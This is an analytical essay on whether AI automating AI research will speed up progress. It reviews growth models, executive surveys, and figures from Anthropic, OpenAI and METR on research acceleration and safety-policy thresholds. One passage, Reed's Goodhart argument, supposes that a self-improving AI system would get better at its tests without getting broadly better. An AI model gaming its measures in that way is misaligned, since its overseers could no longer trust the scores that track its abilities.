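Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, doubts that AI companies are close to building systems that learn as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that the companies pay an industry of suppliers to build environments where models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that human-level AI is not imminent unless models will soon teach themselves on the job, in which case this effort is pointless.

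Narayanan and Kapoor attribute how little AI has changed so far to slow diffusion, but Patel dismisses that as an excuse and thinks models still lack important abilities. If organisations are the obstacle, even a much better model will spread slowly, whereas if missing abilities are the obstacle, a model that learned on the job as well as a new employee could spread fast, with every copy in use gathering experience.

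Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) uses the need for practice to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed predicts that an AI system improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

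Reed argues that if skills came bundled with general intelligence, AI companies would not need to buy them one at a time, as they do now. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for models, describes each environment as a week's work by an engineer to correct a single observed failure.

Reed argues that for most skills, the companies have nothing for a model to practise on. The internet holds a vast amount of code, which is the work itself. But for closing a business deal or negotiating with an armed group, it holds mostly commentary and little record of anyone doing it. Training on this material is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Reed thinks AI is in the same position for most other jobs as it would be for coding if the internet had never existed.

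Forecasters often reply that better algorithms will let models learn from less data, as people do. Reed answers that learning more efficiently does not help where the relevant data is absent. He also rejects the idea that AI systems could generate practice data by simulation, for two reasons.

Reed argues that a laboratory with no access to the real task cannot tell whether its simulation is any good. Even in programming, he notes, people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real programs. His second argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers, rivals and voters reveal what they want only by acting, so some of the information does not exist until a product reaches them. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game in which the strategies he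 prepares usually fail within minutes of meeting real opponents.

A company might also avoid the problem by first inventing an algorithm that learns quickly from experience and then releasing the AI. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a good one without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Much of this is plausible for work that depends on other people's reactions, and it fits the results of Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work. But Reed gives no measurement of how much training on some tasks improves performance on others, and he admits he may be underrating this effect. People handle unfamiliar jobs partly with abilities they developed elsewhere, and models might too. His isolated data centre is also an extreme case. AI companies already have many customers, and each new model could learn from how they used the last one, at least where they agree to share their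 data. If Reed is right, progress in most fields will take as long as deployment does, which could be much less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to AI research. An AI company has its own code, records of its past experiments and a steady supply of unsolved research problems, and it can run a new program to see whether it works. The argument does apply to judging whether a new model is better in general or only on the tests.

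### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues express this difference mathematically, using their distinction between narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Algorithmic progress speeds itself up when

a + bc > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in the algorithms directly changes the pace of further improvement. It equals 1 − β in the equation for producing ideas. The term *b* is the effect of a 1 per cent gain in narrow capability on that pace, and *c* is the gain in narrow capability from 1 per cent better algorithms. Broad capabilities do not appear in the condition.

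For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition has to include another number, *d*:

a + bc + d > 1

*d* measures whether better algorithms keep improving broad abilities at the same rate. If they do, *d* is zero and the two conditions are identical. If each further gain in the algorithms improves broad abilities less, because suitable training data runs out, *d* is negative.

If *a* + *bc* is 1.2 and *d* is −0.3, then by the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they are improving about four times as fast as at the start, but broad abilities are improving at half their initial rate. An AI company could then report much faster algorithmic progress even though its customers saw broad abilities improve more slowly.

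Reed's argument is a reason to expect a negative *d*. Cunningham and colleagues find such a gap plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They add that the gap could close if a system built only to improve benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates itself while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed would reply that a laboratory could not reliably pick out that algorithm. Researchers could test this by training models mainly on code and mathematics, then measuring their progress at jobs they had never practised.

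These models do not determine how large the narrow field is. Cunningham and colleagues think it could include software, mathematics, games, and parts of computational chemistry that lead to new materials. An acceleration confined to fields like these would still have large but very uneven effects.

### Money as a feedback loop

Adoption also funds research, because developers spend their earnings on chips and data, which lets them build more useful AI and earn more. In the model from Cunningham and colleagues, this loop can raise capabilities even if nobody improves an algorithm, because the extra chips allow larger training runs. The loop can run through the whole economy or a single company. One company can grow a great deal without visibly changing national output, and can buy more chips without much affecting their price.

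The money loop adds to the research loop, so neither has to be strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a 9 per cent gain in research productivity where 15 per cent was needed, which gives the research loop about 0.6 of the required strength. In their model, the loops that run through revenue would then have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody knows whether they do, because finding out would require estimates of five more effects, including the effect of extra compute on capabilities and of better capabilities on revenue.

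Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue has grown about threefold a year at AI companies, and faster at some, but that investors still supply most of the money the companies spend. The loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn. This lets spending run ahead of adoption, sometimes for years, but disappointing adoption could also cut off the money before any technical limit applied.

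If a company with Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year tripled it every year, it would earn more than $5 trillion a year after four years. Customers could pay that much only if AI were doing a large part of the economy's work, so slow adoption would limit the money available for chips.

Political opposition can have the same effect sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local protests got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. A company would avoid this obstacle if it improved its software on the chips it already had, but not if it needed ever larger training runs.

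### Research and ordinary work in one model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that law and medicine might adopt AI slowly, but wrote that "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough". In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) built a model of the whole economy to find out when this would be true.

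The model divides work into software research, chip research, all other research and ordinary production. AI does a given share of each. The size of the AI workforce is the quality of the software multiplied by the number of chips and by the quality of each chip. Every kind of work can therefore enlarge the workforce, and each does it differently:

- Software research lets the same chips do more work.
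- Chip research makes each chip better.
- Ordinary production creates income, part of which buys more chips.
- Other research raises TFP, and so raises income from the same workers and machines.

Suppose that the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent. The extra workers improve software and chips and raise output, and all of these enlarge the AI workforce again. If this further growth is more than 1 per cent, each round is larger than the one before and growth is explosive, which means faster than exponential. The condition is

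r_S f_S + r_h f_h + r_A f_A / 0.6 + f_Y > 1

Each *f* is the share of the work that AI does in software research (*S*), chip research (*h*), other research (*A*) or ordinary production (*Y*). Each *r* is the returns to research effort in that field. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. Dividing by it accounts for firms investing part of their extra income in more machines, which raises income again.

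Davidson and colleagues take their values for chips (5) and the whole economy (0.32) from Bloom and colleagues, and their value for software (0.825) from the chess program Stockfish. The table uses these values in the condition for a case where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of everything else.

| Kind of work | Effect if AI did all of it | Share AI does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
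| Software research | 0.83 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Ordinary production | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Other research | 0.53 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.15 |

The total is above 1, although software research alone is below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same case with a starting point matched to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, the economy reached a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Since output cannot be infinite, the result means that growth would by then be too fast for the model to describe.

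The condition combines both sides of the dispute over reference classes in one sum, and growth becomes explosive when that sum exceeds 1. The software term is the loop in which AI research enlarges its own workforce. The production term is the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect to reinforce itself. Full automation of ordinary production contributes exactly 1, so adding even a little automated research would make growth explosive. If AI did the same share of every kind of work, a share of about 14 per cent would be enough. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore holds in this model only if the returns to software research are above 1. Below that, automating AI research still supplies most of the sum needed, but something else has to supply the rest.

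Most of the rest comes from chips, and without their contribution the total in the table falls to 0.90. Automating 5 per cent of ordinary production adds very little, so slow adoption by shops, banks and hospitals would hardly change the result. But slow adoption by chip designers could prevent the explosion. Chip designers are technical companies that do much of their work on computers and compete fiercely, which is a reason to expect them to adopt AI earlier than most.

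The result depends on several assumptions.

- AI really does the stated shares of the work. Davidson and colleagues set these shares themselves, and in the 2025 version no manager or regulator can delay them.
- The returns to chip research are high and stay high. The total falls below 1 if they are less than about 2, and the estimate of 5 comes from four decades in which transistor density grew steadily.
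- The returns to software research are above about 0.67. The rough correction for experiments gave 0.63 for language models on a fixed stock of chips, although here the stock grows.
- Researchers in the 2025 version need no chips for experiments. The software equation has only labour in it.
- Tasks that AI cannot do never put a ceiling on output. The 2025 version sets the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work at 1. The 2026 paper allows for bottlenecks and still finds explosive growth, provided AI takes over tasks fast enough.
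- Firms turn a steady share of their income into chips, and factories can supply them.

The last assumption looks weakest for chip production, because a new factory takes years to build. That would delay the gains from higher income and better chip designs, but not the gains from software. The total shows only whether growth eventually accelerates. The six years come from the assumed starting pace and how quickly each improvement takes effect.

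### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on adoption outside AI companies, covering nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

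An earlier version of the abstract put the share at "over 80%", probably because it counted only firms that had seen no effect on either labour productivity or employment. People Matters, a trade publication, reports that in the March 2026 version, 89 per cent of firms saw no effect on labour productivity and more than 90 per cent saw none on employment.

The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. About half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. The gain works out to a little under 0.5 per cent a year, about a quarter of the recent growth rate of American labour productivity. Employees in the same study predicted that AI would raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

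*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey of nearly 750 executives, similarly found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment. Larger companies expected to cut staff, while smaller ones expected to add a few. Companies were shifting from routine clerical jobs towards skilled technical ones, so AI could be changing work considerably without much changing the total number of jobs.

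These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the present. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because both studies date from March 2026 or earlier and cover a period when most models were far less capable than today's. Executives may also miss gains that staff make by using AI informally. Some benefits never appear in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and the answers implied benefits well above what AI companies earn.

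The executives' answers also cannot show whether AI research is accelerating. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes the larger survey as representative of firms in each country, which means it includes very few AI developers or chip designers. Nine in ten firms could truthfully report no effect from AI even if the few that build it were working several times faster.

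## What the AI companies' own figures show so far

AI companies have gone further than anyone else in automating their own research, and since 2025 they have published some figures on it. If better AI speeds up AI research at all, the effect should be noticeable inside these companies by now.

### How much of the work AI does

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer contributed was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer contributed eight times as much per day as in 2024.

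In September Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how well they judge who led a project.

Claude has improved most at research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was.

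Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Anthropic's best model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Selecting moments where the researcher had chosen badly favours the models. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were judged better about 20 per cent of the time.

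Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026) notes that the median was about $150 in July, and guesses that it jumped when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

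People still directed the work. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents did.

Most of OpenAI's figures, including the 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal coding models, measure how much AI its researchers use, which is an input to research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown considerably. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures.

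### From code to research output

An eightfold increase in code raises researchers' total output by less than eightfold, because they also choose questions, plan experiments and interpret results. AI progress rises by even less, because it also depends on chips.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the first of these differences (Kwa 2026). He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of the other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

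If code output rises eightfold, researchers produce between 2.75 and 2.91 times as much overall, whether the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5 or 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move most of their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for code output to rise that much. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

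Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI tends to write more lines for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code were inflated by the middle of that range, the true increase would be about 4.4-fold and researchers' output would roughly double. People also ask AI for code they would not otherwise have written, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa allows for such problems and reaches a central estimate of 2.5-fold, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

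### What staff report and what trials find

Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids the problem of counting lines of code, but people judge this badly. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. They thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower on average.

That result is now out of date, because Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, and the tools have since improved a great deal. METR tried to repeat the experiment but reported in February that the new data were unreliable (METR 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who expected the largest gains were probably among them. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR thought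 developers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but could no longer say how much.

METR then surveyed technical workers. In the May 2026 results, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 (METR, 2026). Speed rises more than value because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. Looking back, respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3-fold, though the trial had found a slowdown at around that time. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

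Staff at Anthropic reported much larger gains. In an earlier survey, employees estimated a 50 per cent productivity gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic included the figure in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, but later said the true gain was probably somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and considered it little evidence about the level of risk.

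### How much faster research goes

The same system card said that AI fell "well short" of doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if its staff were right that the gain was fourfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which a 3.5-fold speed-up would be enough. The formula defines the pace of research as the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45.

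The table assumes a power law of this kind for all three. Its last column starts from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's study of Anthropic in October.

| Source of the estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace of progress | Pace of progress if staff work four times as fast | Staff speed-up needed for a 1.7-fold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
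| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times | 1.3 times | about 17 times |

If METR's estimate for October is roughly right, Anthropic's assumption implies that its staff were by then working about 17 times as fast as they could without AI. The other two assumptions imply only about a threefold speed-up, which is much closer to Kwa's estimate and to what the staff had reported. Anthropic therefore probably underestimated how much its progress would speed up when its staff worked faster.

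### Whether the loop can sustain itself

To test whether the speed-up can sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiplied three quantities and checked whether the product exceeded 1:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

- The returns to research effort, *r*, are about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
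- Better algorithms add about 6.5 points each time they multiply efficiency by 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms). Cunningham and colleagues infer this from the effect of extra training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capability equally.
- The gain in research effort per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop in which AI improves AI research would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

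To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their baseline. It was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, it rose by about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

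The 9 per cent figure is generous in one respect, because staff were estimating their own output, while the threshold concerns all research effort, including experiments. The 1.4-fold to twofold gains in METR's survey would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But 9 per cent is an average, and a point is probably worth more now than in early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

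The threshold is as uncertain as the gain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the threshold each would give if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research effort | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (all software improvements, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |
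| 3.5-fold (all software improvements, lower estimate) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 2.5-fold (main training run, at frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 1.5-fold (main training run, at small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |

A gain of 9 per cent per point would already be above the threshold with the highest estimate, but far below it with the lowest.

The paper also suggests a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. If each point of capability makes AI researchers 15 to 30 per cent more effective, the gain for research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of the R&D budget that a company spends on running them. To reach the threshold, the share would have to be at least half, and possibly more than the entire budget. No company publishes this share. OpenAI's 100-fold rise suggests it is growing quickly, but it could still be small if it started very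 small.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli's estimate, which uses different data, also puts AI research near the threshold.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

If automation is speeding up research, AI's abilities should be improving faster. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, so its growth has risen from about 3.3-fold a year to eightfold. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour ones two years later.

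Companies were also training models on more compute each year, which alone would lengthen the time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that compute and time horizons both used to grow about three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons have since grown about tenfold a year, but the growth of compute has not sped up to match, so something else must have contributed.

AI doing research need not have caused that. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Claude Code did not exist until February 2025. The speed-up coincided with reasoning models and a greater use of reinforcement learning, which people developed. In the forum post's scenario, where this was a one-time gain and the old trend returns in 2027, models would have time horizons about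 ten times longer than they would otherwise have had, but progress would be no faster than before the speed-up.

The results also depend on the kind of test. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. METR's time horizon is also becoming less useful. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure.

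A second acceleration began in late 2025 and is harder to explain without automation. Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend on the capabilities index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that progress became 1.9 times faster if Anthropic starts the new trend with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times faster if it starts with Opus 4.6. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be a one-off, caused by an increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

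METR's November assessment of Anthropic covers a longer period. Its main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline starts at about the time of the 2024 acceleration, so the new acceleration is in addition to that one.

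Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If compute kept growing at its usual pace, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. For example, if compute and software used to contribute equally, and total progress doubles while the contribution of compute stays the same, the contribution of software has to triple.

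Even a tripling would not show that progress can sustain its own acceleration, because the companies were also adding staff and chips. A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration still amplifies other sources of progress. If the loop has about 0.6 of the required strength, each gain produces a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. Progress could therefore settle at more than twice its old pace. A pace of about twice the old one fits this case as well as it fits the early months of self-sustaining acceleration. In the second case, the pace would keep rising even if staff and chips grew no faster, but one year of data is too short to test this.

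### Why the companies' readings matter

Whether the speed-up is just below or just above twofold matters to Anthropic because its safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises this threshold as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company's August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

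The public version of the August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

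A company that wants to avoid stricter safeguards has a reason to prefer the lower figure, but a company selling shares has a reason to prefer the higher one. Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion, and while urging an industry-wide pause (Nolan 2026). OpenAI's report appeared alongside a call by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to slow down (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Large figures also support the case for a pause or slowdown. Because companies have reasons to prefer both higher and lower figures, a reader can't correct for these interests simply by lowering every number.

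Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and it will apply more strongly as the figures become more revealing.

### The data still missing

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies could share without giving away much. The most important concern the quantities in their calibration:

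- How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024.
- How each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.
- How many staff are researchers and how many are engineers, and how senior they are. Outsiders mostly have to use total headcount.
- What share of technical advances AI produces, and how well agents do on real training problems instead of benchmark questions.
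- How much more productive researchers become with a better model. Existing trials compare working with AI and working without it, while the calibration needs the value of one more point of capability.

OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies, itself included, to track their progress publicly. Some of the missing information would cost almost nothing to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, instead of running an expensive experiment, a company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, a shortage of compute would soon limit what extra AI researchers could add.
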